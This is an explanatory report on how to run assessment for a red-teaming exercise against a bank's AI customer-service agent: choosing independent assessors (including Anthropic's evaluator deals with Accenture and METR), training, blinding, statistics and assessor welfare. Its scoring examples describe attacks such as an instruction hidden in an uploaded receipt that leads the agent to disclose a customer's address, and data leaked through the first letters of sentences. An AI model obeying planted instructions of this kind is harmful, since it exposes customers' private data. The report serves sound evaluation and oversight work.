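Some of these ties, such as shares in the bank, should exclude a candidate. Others only limit which logs the candidate can score. Someone who used to work with two of the twenty red-teamers can still score the attempts of the other eighteen. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A waiting period before an audit weakens old loyalties, and one afterwards makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job.

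A small bias can change a decision. The bank planned to block the release after five serious successes, and its scale rates "several account details" as moderate but a "full payment history" as serious. Suppose four successes are clearly serious, and in a fifth the agent reveals eleven months of a customer's twelve-month payment history. An assessor who wants the agent released can rate the fifth as moderate, which avoids the block, and few people would call that dishonest.

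Agreement between assessors doesn't rule out such a bias. Two employees of a consultancy that hopes for more work from the bank may both choose "moderate" and produce a high kappa. The bank should therefore pair assessors from different employers wherever it can.

### Assigning assessors to attempts

Suppose four assessors have passed the screening, two of them read Russian, and 120 of the 1,000 attempts are in Russian. Scoring every attempt twice takes 2,000 readings, or 500 per assessor. The two Russian readers each score all 120 Russian logs and 380 others, while the other two assessors each score 500 non-Russian logs. This way, everyone has the same workload and every log gets two competent readers.

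Within these limits, exercise control should assign the logs at random and vary the pairs. A coordinator who chooses who gets each log could unintentionally send the embarrassing ones to the most lenient assessor. Random assignment also stops one red-teamer's results from depending on a single strict assessor. The Russian logs are an exception, because the same pair scores all of them. If the agent looks more vulnerable in Russian, the bank should have a third Russian reader rescore a sample before concluding that the language caused the difference.

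### Testing independence

Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues in Fathom's article that an evaluator cannot simply assert independence, and that someone outside the relationship has to validate it. This is easier if the outsider can ask questions with factual answers:

| Question | What to check | A workable answer for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessors? | Who wrote the shortlist and who chose from it | The board's risk committee approves a list and exercise control draws names from it |
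| Who pays them? | The contract and the source of the money | The bank deposits a fixed fee with a third party before the first attempt |
| What other business do they do with the owner? | Recent and planned contracts | None with the bank or the supplier of its language model |
| Who can dismiss them? | The termination clause | The risk committee, for listed reasons that appear in the report |
| Does future work depend on the result? | Renewal terms and the share of income from this client | The original contract already covers the second round |

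A company that can approach several evaluators may pick the one it expects to be most lenient, and that choice can bias the assessment even if the evaluator is sincere. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In the bank exercise, the manager who has to meet the launch date should have no part in choosing the assessor.

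An assessor's other business with a company can threaten its independence more than the assessment fee does. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. One scandal cannot show how often this happens, but they also mention empirical work on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour. They report nothing comparable for AI.

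The power to dismiss an assessor can work as a threat even if nobody uses it. An assessor who has scored three critical successes on the first day may hesitate over a fourth if the bank can end the contract that evening. The bank can reduce this fear by promising the full fee whatever happens and agreeing that completed scores stay in the record.

The prospect of future work is the hardest influence on assessors to detect, because a client need not explain why it didn't renew a contract. Koivula and Tlaie recommend that assessors rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. But if new assessors score the repaired agent, a fall in the success rate could come from a difference in scoring rather than from the repair. The bank can avoid this by contracting the same assessors for both rounds at the start, and can replace them for the next product.

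### Accenture's appointment at Anthropic

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 passes some of these tests and fails others. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would red-team its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty's job is broader than that of the bank's assessors because it will both attack the models and judge them, but the same questions about money and power apply.

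Also on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions. Leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

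Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership, since neither company has described any stake or governing role for Anthropic. But it does not seem to meet the condition on other business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes Accenture as the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An alarming finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies' press releases did not acknowledge or address this potential conflict.

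No public evidence shows whether Accenture's payment depends on its findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but the signatories' condition allows a fixed fee from the company under evaluation. Promising future contracts in return for good results would count as a reward and break the condition, but such a promise could be made without a written record.

Anthropic defends direct payment as a temporary measure, citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, and says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can appoint other evaluators. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. This is a reasonable argument about expertise, but Accenture gained much of that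 knowledge by helping businesses adopt AI, which also creates the conflict of interest.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its own criteria. Evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. A very large consultancy can pass a test of financial dependence more easily than the open letter's test of other business with the company, because one client provides only a small part of its income. The Enron case suggests that a test of financial dependence may be too lenient, because a client can matter a great deal to the partners who manage its account even if the firm would survive losing it.

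Keeping the evaluators in a separate unit might help if Faculty's staff had managers, bonuses and promotions that did not depend on Accenture's sales of Claude. So far the case shows a conflict of interest but no distorted finding. In mid-October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage.

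### METR's different conflicts

METR, a nonprofit, has nearly the opposite profile. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models), according to its *Featured Research* page. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

| Question | Accenture | METR |
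|---|---|---|
| Who selected it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR's own funders, with free access and tokens from AI companies |
| Other business with Anthropic? | Claude Code customer, joint business group | None reported |
| Personal ties? | None reported | Some staff are close to employees of AI companies |

NPR quotes METR's disclosure that free computing and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. According to Gyges, METR's staff would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the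 people they audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Gyges's point about authority is weaker now because, a month after he wrote, Anthropic formally gave up any veto over METR's findings, apart from narrow redactions. It still has force because no law obliges Anthropic to keep using METR. The open letter's three conditions, as AFP reports them, also don't cover personal ties, so an evaluator could meet all three while its staff share flats with the people they assess. The signatories call these conditions a minimum.

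Gyges built much of his case on what METR had published about itself. Disclosure lets readers judge how much to discount a finding, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator that discloses little may look more independent than METR because critics have less to quote.

### Direct payment or a common fund

Paying an assessor directly is simple and lets the work start at once, but the client then controls the assessor's next payment. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies instead contribute to a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. The nonprofit would take advice from industry and civil society, set selection criteria such as experience in red teaming, and give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference.

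Who chooses the assessors matters as much as who pays them. If companies paid into a shared pool but still picked their own assessors, the assessors would have the same reason to please them. Having a third party choose the assessors would help more, even if companies still paid them, because a company that pays a fixed fee but cannot choose who receives it has little to offer in return for leniency.

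Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, or four times the top of that range. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure covers building capacity as well as paying for evaluations, but it suggests that 0.05% might not pay for embedded teams at several companies.

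A common fund would have conflicts too. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, a large company could threaten to leave after a harsh report. The fund could require several years' payment in advance, but only a legal obligation to contribute would remove the threat. Government funding would avoid this problem, but a government that buys AI systems or wants its own companies to succeed is not neutral.

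Philanthropy already funds some evaluators without company money, but Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. It also doesn't change who selects the evaluators, since Anthropic decides which nonprofits to admit whether or not it pays them.

A single bank cannot set up an industry fund for a two-day exercise, but it can copy the useful parts by paying the whole fee to a third party in advance, at the same rate for a success as for a failure, and letting someone outside the product team choose the assessors. Several banks could share a list of qualified assessors and draw from it at random. Paying per log keeps the cost predictable but rewards haste, so the banks could withhold part of the fee until a second person has rescored a random sample.

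### When qualified people are scarce

Strict independence rules are harder to follow in a small field. The chief executive of Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, also told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. Chowdhury says in Fathom's article that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" for now.

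Some precautions make the shortage worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, AI companies and evaluators have discussed preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The aim is to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one client depends more on that client. Long cooling-off periods would also exclude people who recently left an AI company and know how its systems work.

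An organiser should accept less independence when the expertise it needs is rarer. Very few people can judge whether a frontier model is secretly undermining its own training, and most of them know someone at a leading AI company, so METR has a better case than the bank for a policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias" against each other. The bank has little excuse for hiring an assessor with commercial ties to it, because thousands of people can compare a ledger with a refund policy.

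If the only available expert has a conflict of interest, the organiser can let the expert advise and have others decide the score. Suppose the only specialist who understands the agent's fraud filter works for the company that built it. The specialist can explain in writing what a log entry means. Two assessors with no tie to the company then decide the score, and the report names the specialist's employer. The assessors may still defer to the specialist on everything, so exercise control should ask them, before they score, what evidence would change their minds. If they cannot say, the specialist is in effect deciding the score, and the bank should mark the attempt as unresolved until it finds someone else who understands the filter.

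## Training and qualifying assessors

The four assessors who passed the bank's screening bring habits from their own professions. A privacy specialist may treat any doubtful disclosure as a breach, while a payments auditor may ignore sums too small to matter in an audit. Training has to replace these habits with the bank's scoring rule, and a test has to show whether it did.

### Practising with the rule

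The assessors first read the scoring rule, the refund policy and the list of test customers. A trainer from exercise control then takes them through a few scored logs and explains each score by pointing to the relevant words in the rule. At least one of these logs should show a failure that looks like a success, such as a promised refund with no ledger entry.

Next, each assessor scores 30 practice logs alone and writes down the evidence and the passage of the rule that support each score. In a group, the first confident speaker could settle a question that the others would have answered differently.

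The practice logs need reference labels. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, a dissertation on scoring school essays, Raczynski (2014) had experts score each essay separately before they agreed on a final mark. He kept the separate marks to see how far the experts had disagreed, on the assumption that essays they disagreed about are harder to score. Two experts who will not serve as assessors can label the practice logs in the same way. The bank should include some logs on which they disagree. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the automated judges disagreed on most of the real successes, so a set of only easy logs would leave out the kind of case that matters most.

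The assessors then compare and explain their scores, and the trainer reveals the reference label only after the discussion. Suppose an attacker types a stranger's email address and asks for a password reset, and the agent replies that it has sent a link to "the account registered at that address". Two assessors score the attack as a failure because the attacker supplied the address, while the other two score it as a success because the attacker has learned that this person is a customer of the bank. Both readings are reasonable, so the rule is ambiguous. Exercise control adds a sentence to it saying that confirming someone is a customer counts as a minor disclosure, and issues the new version before the red team starts.

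If all four assessors get the same log wrong, the rule or the label is probably at fault, but the bank should talk to any assessor who keeps making an error the others don't. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* used a statistical model to look for patterns of error in trainees' scores. The analysis identified several trainees who rated particular crews inconsistently, and it also produced information about the rating form and the training materials. With four assessors and 30 logs, the bank can look for these patterns in a table of the scores, without a statistical model.

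### Evidence that training works

The bank's procedure is a version of frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a common standard from scored examples, practise on new ones and hear why their scores were right or wrong. An older method, rater error training, warned raters against suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high marks. Raczynski describes a 1980 experiment in which Bernardin and Pence had 72 students rate college instructors. Students who had heard these warnings avoided the patterns, but their ratings were less accurate than those of students with no training. In a 1984 study of 108 students, Pulakos compared the two methods, a combination of them, and no training. Frame-of-reference training gave the most accurate ratings and error training alone the least accurate.

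These results suggest that the trainer should never tell the bank's assessors that they are finding too many successes, or what share to expect, because an assessor can correct the share by changing scores that were right. Discussing particular logs is safer.

Later reviews support frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt combined 29 studies of rater training in 1994 and found that this method had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and again found that the method works, though the size of the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. The largest gains were in behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what a person actually did, and in Borman's differential accuracy, which is roughly the correlation between a rater's scores and the expert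 scores across the people rated.

An assessor's scores on the bank of scored logs should be close to the experts' scores, not just correlated with them. An assessor who rates every log one point too high on a five-point scale can correlate perfectly with the experts and still place many failures above the cutoff. Training may not remove such differences in severity. Raczynski summarises a 1998 study in which Weigle found that training made 16 essay raters more consistent with themselves, but some remained stricter than others.

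Most of the research also concerns a different kind of work, in which managers rate employees or students rate instructors, usually on scales with several points. The bank's assessors mostly make yes-or-no decisions and can check a ledger, which should make accuracy easier. But successes are rare in their logs, and the assessors must concentrate for 50 hours. The workplace studies express the gain from training as an effect size in standard deviations, which the bank could not use to work out how many leaked addresses a trained assessor will notice.

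Assessors may not need to train as a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to group training or to self-paced training with the same materials and individual meetings with a trainer. They then scored 50 essays that experts had already marked. The cheaper self-paced method proved equally effective, although he had expected the group discussions to help. The experiment had no untrained group, so it does not show how much either method improved scoring. *Rater training*, a study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, used a more rigorous control group than earlier research and found that repeated practice ratings improve accuracy. If time is short, the bank should cut the presentation and keep the practice. It still needs one discussion to discover ambiguities like the password reset.

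### How emergency exercises prepare evaluators

Emergency exercises have used trained evaluators for much longer than AI red teaming has. In these exercises, officials rehearse their response to a disaster while evaluators watch and judge how well they do. In the United States, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) gives federal, state, tribal and local governments a common method for running such exercises. According to the slides of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Training Course* (2024), one of the programmes that shaped it was Radiological Emergency Preparedness, through which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps communities prepare for accidents at nuclear power plants.

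Preparation begins with the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021), which teaches the doctrine that FEMA set out in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Its audience includes evaluators, planners, controllers, programme managers and senior leaders. Participants take a final exam and can obtain a certificate.

Before each exercise, evaluators also need a briefing on that event. In the practitioner's guide *Managing an Exercise Program*, Riecker says every evaluator should attend, however experienced, and suggests extra training for novices. The briefing and the written plan should tell evaluators how to behave, how far they may interact with the participants, how to take notes and when to hand them in. Evaluators receive exercise evaluation guides, which are forms that direct their attention to what the exercise is meant to test.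 Riecker warns that organisers will not get good evaluations unless they invest in training and guides.

The bank can copy the briefing almost unchanged. Its assessors need to know whether they may question a red-teamer, whom to ask about an unreadable log and when their scores are due. Their evaluation guide would be a scoring sheet with separate fields for the ledger entry, the matching customer record and the version of the rule.

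The certificate is less useful as a model. A course for senior leaders and evaluators can give them a shared vocabulary, but passing it doesn't show that two evaluators would rate the same response the same way. This is difficult to test in emergency management, because a live exercise happens once and each evaluator sees it from a different place. The bank can test this more easily because it can give every candidate the same logs.

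### A qualifying test with 40 logs

The test needs fresh logs, because the candidates have heard the answers to the practice set. Suppose a candidate receives 20 successes and 20 failures, recognises 16 of the successes and correctly rejects 19 of the failures. The candidate's catch rate, the share of successes recognised, is 80%. That looks respectable, but 20 logs are a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

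(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of logs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The candidate could be an excellent assessor or one who misses two successes in five. (The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it extends past 100%.)

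The result for failures looks better but leaves the bank with a bigger problem. The interval for 19 out of 20 runs from 76% to 99%, so the candidate may wrongly count 1% to 24% of failures as successes. The bank's valid attempts include 855 failures, so the candidate could report between about 8 and 202 false successes, compared with 45 real ones. A second reader and the adjudicator would remove some of them, but the bank cannot tell from the test whether the candidate would create a handful of disputes or hundreds.

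A pass mark doesn't solve this. Suppose candidates must recognise at least 16 of the 20 successes:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% |

The test keeps out most very weak candidates and admits most very good ones, but luck has a large influence on the results of those in between. Resits make this problem worse, since a candidate with a true catch rate of 70% has a 42% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, even with new logs each time.

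A longer test with 100 successes and 300 failures would narrow the intervals. At the same observed rates, they would be about 71% to 87% for the catch rate and 3% to 8% for failures wrongly counted as successes. But scoring those 400 logs would take 40 hours at six minutes each, nearly as long as the 50 hours each assessor spends on real scoring. Such a test could make sense for a pool of assessors that several banks share and use for years, but not for one exercise.

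The bank should instead use the 40 logs to catch misunderstandings, for which a candidate's written reasons are more informative than the total score. A candidate who misses four disclosures in difficult Russian conversations might still do well on English logs. But one who twice accepts the agent's word for a refund has not understood the rule and needs more training before trying again.

Half of the test logs are successes, compared with about one in twenty in the exercise. A candidate who expects a success in every second log may read more carefully than an assessor who has just read 30 failures in a row, so assessors could miss a larger share of successes in the exercise than they did in the test.

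### Hidden check items

Exercise control can mix check items, which are logs with reference labels, into assessors' ordinary work to see how they score under real conditions. If each assessor received 40 check items, 10 successes and 30 failures, among the 500 real logs, this would add four hours of reading per person. The assessors should know that check items exist but not which logs they are, so the check items need the same format, dates and kinds of customer as the rest. Exercise control removes them before calculating the attack success rate so that the bank doesn't count attacks that never took place.

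The main purpose is to detect drift, a gradual change in the standard that an assessor applies. The red team attacks for two days, but each assessor scores logs for about two weeks. On the first day of scoring, an assessor may look up every address in the customer database. By the fourth day, she may accept any address that looks familiar. Nearby logs could also affect her scores. Raczynski lists "contrast error", in which a rater compares a performance with those around it instead of with the standard. For example, a £40 refund might seem too minor to record after a run of leaked card numbers.

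Ten successes are too few to measure one assessor's catch rate, and the difference between one miss and two could easily be chance, so exercise control should look for repeated errors of the same kind. With one check item after roughly every 12 real logs, it can also estimate when the errors began. If an assessor gets the last three checks wrong in the same way, exercise control discusses them with her and has the logs since her last correct check rescored. It can also return a log she scored on the first day, with the names changed, to see whether she gives it the same score.

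Exercise control can learn more from the checks by combining them. If the four assessors receive different check items, together they score 120 known failures. Wrongly scoring six of these as successes would put the group's rate of false successes between about 2% and 10%, a much narrower range than the 1% to 24% from one candidate's test. The report can include this range so that readers can judge how many of the bank's successes might be scoring errors.

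If all four assessors begin to make the same mistake, their agreement will hide it, and only the reference labels will reveal the problem.

### Protecting assessors from disturbing material

Most of the bank's logs are dull, but some attackers will threaten the agent, pose as victims of violence or describe suicide to pressure it. Exercises that test an AI system for violent or sexual material produce far more disturbing logs, and scoring every attempt twice means two people have to read them.

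The best evidence about this kind of reading comes from content moderators, who decide whether material should stay on online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and studied 45 people in the United States, including a comparison group of data labellers and technical support staff. In both samples, about 26% of the moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. Clinical interviews with the US participants showed much more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group.

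These figures don't predict what would happen to the bank's assessors. Participants in the international survey had spent at least six hours a week on moderation for at least three months, and many moderators see images and video as well as text. An assessor who reads logs for two weeks has much less exposure. But Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure alone does not determine the risk. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace culture had more severe depression, and those who coped by avoidance had more severe symptoms three months later. The study cannot establish that a poor culture caused the depression, since depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly.

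*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing a malicious person is harder on the mind than watching one, and cites red-teamers who reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Assessors don't invent the attacks, so their work is closer to content moderation. But they can't switch topics as red-teamers can, because what they read is assigned at random.

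Pendse and colleagues suggest protections used in other professions, including limits on exposure, varied assignments, regular debriefing, support from colleagues and confidential care independent of the employer. None has yet been tested on red-teamers. *AURA* (2024) covers content work from moderation to red teaming and draws on a survey of 67 people, 22 interviews and workshops in which 14 participants reviewed its recommendations. Workshops can show whether workers find a measure sensible, but not whether it reduces distress.

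The bank can adopt some of the protections without better evidence because they are cheap. It can describe the worst material to candidates before they sign a contract and let them decline a category of it without losing pay. It can set a daily limit on disturbing logs and spread them among ordinary ones. The scoring software can shrink images and mute sound by default, as moderators already do, provided assessors can restore the original when a score depends on a detail. The contract should also cover confidential counselling, since outside assessors may have no health insurance through the bank.

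Support from colleagues may help assessors, but it needs more care. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Spence and others in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were no less distressed. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit of those services. However, if two assessors discuss an upsetting log before both have scored it, their scores are no longer independent. Each assessor could instead talk to someone who will never score that log, or wait until both scores are in. Confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow these conversations.

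Assessors can also become less sensitive to disturbing material. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators often grow numb over time, which helps them cope. Numbness could lead an assessor to rate severity too low, so that a threat rated serious on the first day is rated moderate by the tenth. Exercise control should include some severe cases among the hidden check items. If an assessor's ratings of these cases fall, exercise control should offer a break as well as correct the score.

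## What assessors see during the exercise, and when they score

So far, the bank's assessors have spent about two weeks reading logs after the red team leaves. They could instead work during the two-day exercise, next to the attackers or with exercise control, and score each attempt as it ends. Where they work determines what evidence they get and who can influence them.

### Beside the red team, with exercise control, or away

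An assessor who sits beside the red team learns what the attackers are trying to do. Suppose an attacker uploads a receipt, asks for "the usual delivery details" and gets an address. The log looks like an ordinary conversation until the attacker explains that he hid an instruction in the receipt. The assessor can also ask him to repeat the attack, which helps distinguish a reliable weakness from a fluke.

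However, the assessor also hears the attacker cheer, and after two days in the same room she may find it hard to tell him that the address was invented. To check for this, exercise control can have someone who never met the red team rescore a random sample of her logs. If the two scorers disagree on ten logs and she scored nine of those as successes, she has probably been scoring the attackers' explanations rather than the logs.

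An assessor in exercise control's room sees different evidence. If the test ledger crashes for 40 minutes, she knows that the refunds missing from that period prove nothing. But the staff around her want the exercise to look well run, so they have a reason to treat doubtful attempts as valid. She may also hear the running total, or meet a manager who is worried about the launch. The warning sign is a mismatch between records, for example if exercise control's incident list shows four outages but the assessors declared almost no attempts from those hours invalid.

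Assessors who work elsewhere and score later avoid most of this pressure. They can read logs in random order and take time to look up an address. But they depend entirely on what exercise control saved. If nobody copied the ledger before an attempt, they cannot tell whether a £40 payment is new, and the test environment may be gone by then. Such an attempt should be marked unresolved, but a tired assessor may call it a failure because nothing in the log proves it succeeded. Exercise control should therefore count unresolved attempts and also look for attempts that were scored as failures on incomplete records.

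Scoring later suits the bank best because it wants a success rate that outsiders can check. One observer who does not score can sit with exercise control and record faults. Live assessment is more useful when someone has to act on a finding at once, for instance if real customer data leaks and exercise control has to halt the exercise.

### Why drill evaluators do not steer

Emergency drills put evaluators on the scene but limit what they may do. In FEMA's doctrine, controllers introduce scripted events on a timeline to make the players act, while evaluators record the players' performance on standard forms. NASEMSO's *functional exercise controller evaluator handbook*, from a US association of emergency medical officials, lets controllers set the pace and prompt players to keep the exercise going, while evaluators observe and document performance against established targets. A template from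 Montana DES, the state's emergency agency, divides the roles the same way and has control staff play outsiders such as reporters and relatives.

One of FEMA's sample objectives shows why the division matters. City staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes. If an evaluator asks at minute 12 whether anyone has thought about the alert, and it goes out at minute 14, the city meets its target but nobody learns whether the staff would have remembered without the question. A controller may ask the same question if the rest of the exercise depends on the alert. The evaluator then notes that the players needed a prompt.

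Evaluators also know things that players don't. Los Angeles County's *Medical Response and Surge Exercise (MRSE) Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024) contains details of the scenario, so the organisers gave it only to controllers and evaluators. The bank's assessors have the full list of test customers. If one of them tells an attacker that an address is made up, the attacker can keep trying until he gets a genuine one. A real criminal couldn't check the agent's answers this way, so the success rate rises for a reason unrelated to the agent. An assessor in the room should therefore give no feedback until the exercise is over, and should write down any conversation with an attacker.

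Drills need evaluators on the scene partly because recordings miss some of what people do in a busy control room. Recordings can capture nearly everything in an AI exercise, so the bank has less reason to put its assessors in the room.

### The evidence record

For each attempt, the record should contain:

- the full transcript, including uploaded files and the agent's standing instructions
- every tool call, with its inputs and the tool's reply
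- the ledger and customer database before and after the attempt
- the version and settings of the model and the agent
- the start and end times

Each item shows assessors something the others don't. If the agent promises a refund that never reaches the ledger, the tool call shows whether it tried to pay, and the tool's reply shows whether an error stopped it. When two attackers target the same test account within a minute of each other, only the times show whose conversation produced the payment. If the supplier updates the language model overnight, the version shows that the attackers were testing a different model on the second day.

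If a filter checks the agent's replies before customers see them, the record should include each reply before and after filtering. *ACEA* (2026), a system that sets automated attackers against automated defences, scores the harm in the unfiltered output separately from the harm that reaches the user. At the bank, a card number that the filter removes is not a disclosure to the attacker, but the engineers will want to know that the agent produced it. *ACEA* can also determine whether an attack succeeded by matching a piece of evidence specified in advance, and it stores the match so that others can check the verdict. The bank's assessors can keep similar evidence by copying the decisive ledger line or customer record into their scoring sheets.

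Before the exercise, someone should try to score a few mock attempts they did not watch, using only the record. If the record lacks a field they need, exercise control can still add it.

### What to hide, and what the output reveals

A complete record contains information that could bias a score, so the bank should store all of it but give assessors a redacted copy. It can replace clock times with minutes since the start of the attempt and hide the version number until scoring ends.

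| Withheld from assessors | Possible bias | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The red-teamer's identity | Trust in a famous hacker, or loyalty to a friend | Favourite tricks, spelling, language |
| The red-teamer's claim of success | Looking only for evidence that supports the claim | Boasts in the chat, or stopping right after a leak |
| The model's name | Expectations about its maker | Writing style, formatting, the agent naming itself |
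| Whether the bank has repaired the agent | Expecting the repair to work | New refusal wording or an extra identity check |
| Other assessors' scores | Copying a colleague | Nothing in the log |

The attackers' claim of success is the hardest item for assessors to do without, because some attacks are easy to miss. For example, an agent might reveal an account number through the first letters of ten sentences. The assessor can score the log and save that score before reading the claim, then decide whether to change the score. If the bank keeps both scores, it can see how often the attackers' claims changed the result.

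Hiding assessors' scores from each other is simple, and it exposes disagreements that would otherwise disappear. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated attacks in several languages, two people checked the outputs from each location. One reviewer for India was much stricter than the automated judge, while the other agreed with it perfectly. If the stricter reviewer had seen the other's scores first, the difference might not have appeared.

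The model's identity is hard to hide because models write in recognisable ways. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that trained classifiers could predict with very high accuracy which model had written a text. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), a classifier identified which of five chat systems had written a text in 97.1% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% with the words shuffled, and 73.1% when the classifier used only formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

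Paraphrasing the replies would not solve the problem. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing weakened these signals but left a substantial part of them. The trained classifiers in the study could also tell apart different adaptations of the same base model, so a classifier might distinguish the original agent from the repaired one. An assessor who reads a few hundred logs may notice much less than a classifier does. For the bank, paraphrasing would also damage the evidence, much as machine translation can.

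The bank can test whether its blinding worked by asking assessors to guess what was hidden from them, as some clinical trials do. Under the *Study Protocol* for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, assessors work physically apart from the treatment team and later guess which treatment each patient received. The trial's staff then compare the share of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, apply the same logic to a stroke trial, where the blinding may have failed if assessors guess right more often than expected by chance.

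For the bank, an assessor could guess whether each of 40 logs came from the original or the repaired agent. The chance of getting 26 or more right by luck is about 4%. But assessors may guess "repaired" simply because an attack failed, which would be a good guess if the repair worked. Exercise control can prevent this by using only failed attempts, 20 from each version. If assessors still guess well, exercise control can learn from their reasons what revealed the version.

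### What clinical trials show about blinding

Medicine has the best evidence on whether blinding changes scores. An unblinded assessor in a clinical trial knows which patients received the new treatment when deciding, for example, whether a wound has healed. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. In most of these trials the outcome required judgement, and nearly all the patients received both assessments.

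For each trial, Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated one odds ratio from the blinded scores and one from the unblinded scores, then divided the unblinded ratio by the blinded one. An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group. When the result of dividing the two ratios was below 1, the unblinded assessors had made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. If the blinded scores gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the unblinded scores would typically give about 0.51.

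A few wrong scores were enough to cause this bias. In the median trial, the two kinds of assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and rescoring 3% of patients would have removed the bias. At the bank, 3% of the 900 valid attempts is 27, more than half the number of true successes.

The errors were also larger in the treated groups, where unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer bad outcomes than blinded ones, against 18% fewer in the comparison groups. Suppose assessors at the bank likewise undercounted successful attacks by 18% before the repair and 35% after it. If 45 attacks actually succeeded each time, they would record about 37 before and 29 after. The measured success rate would fall from 4.1% to 3.2% even though the repair did nothing.

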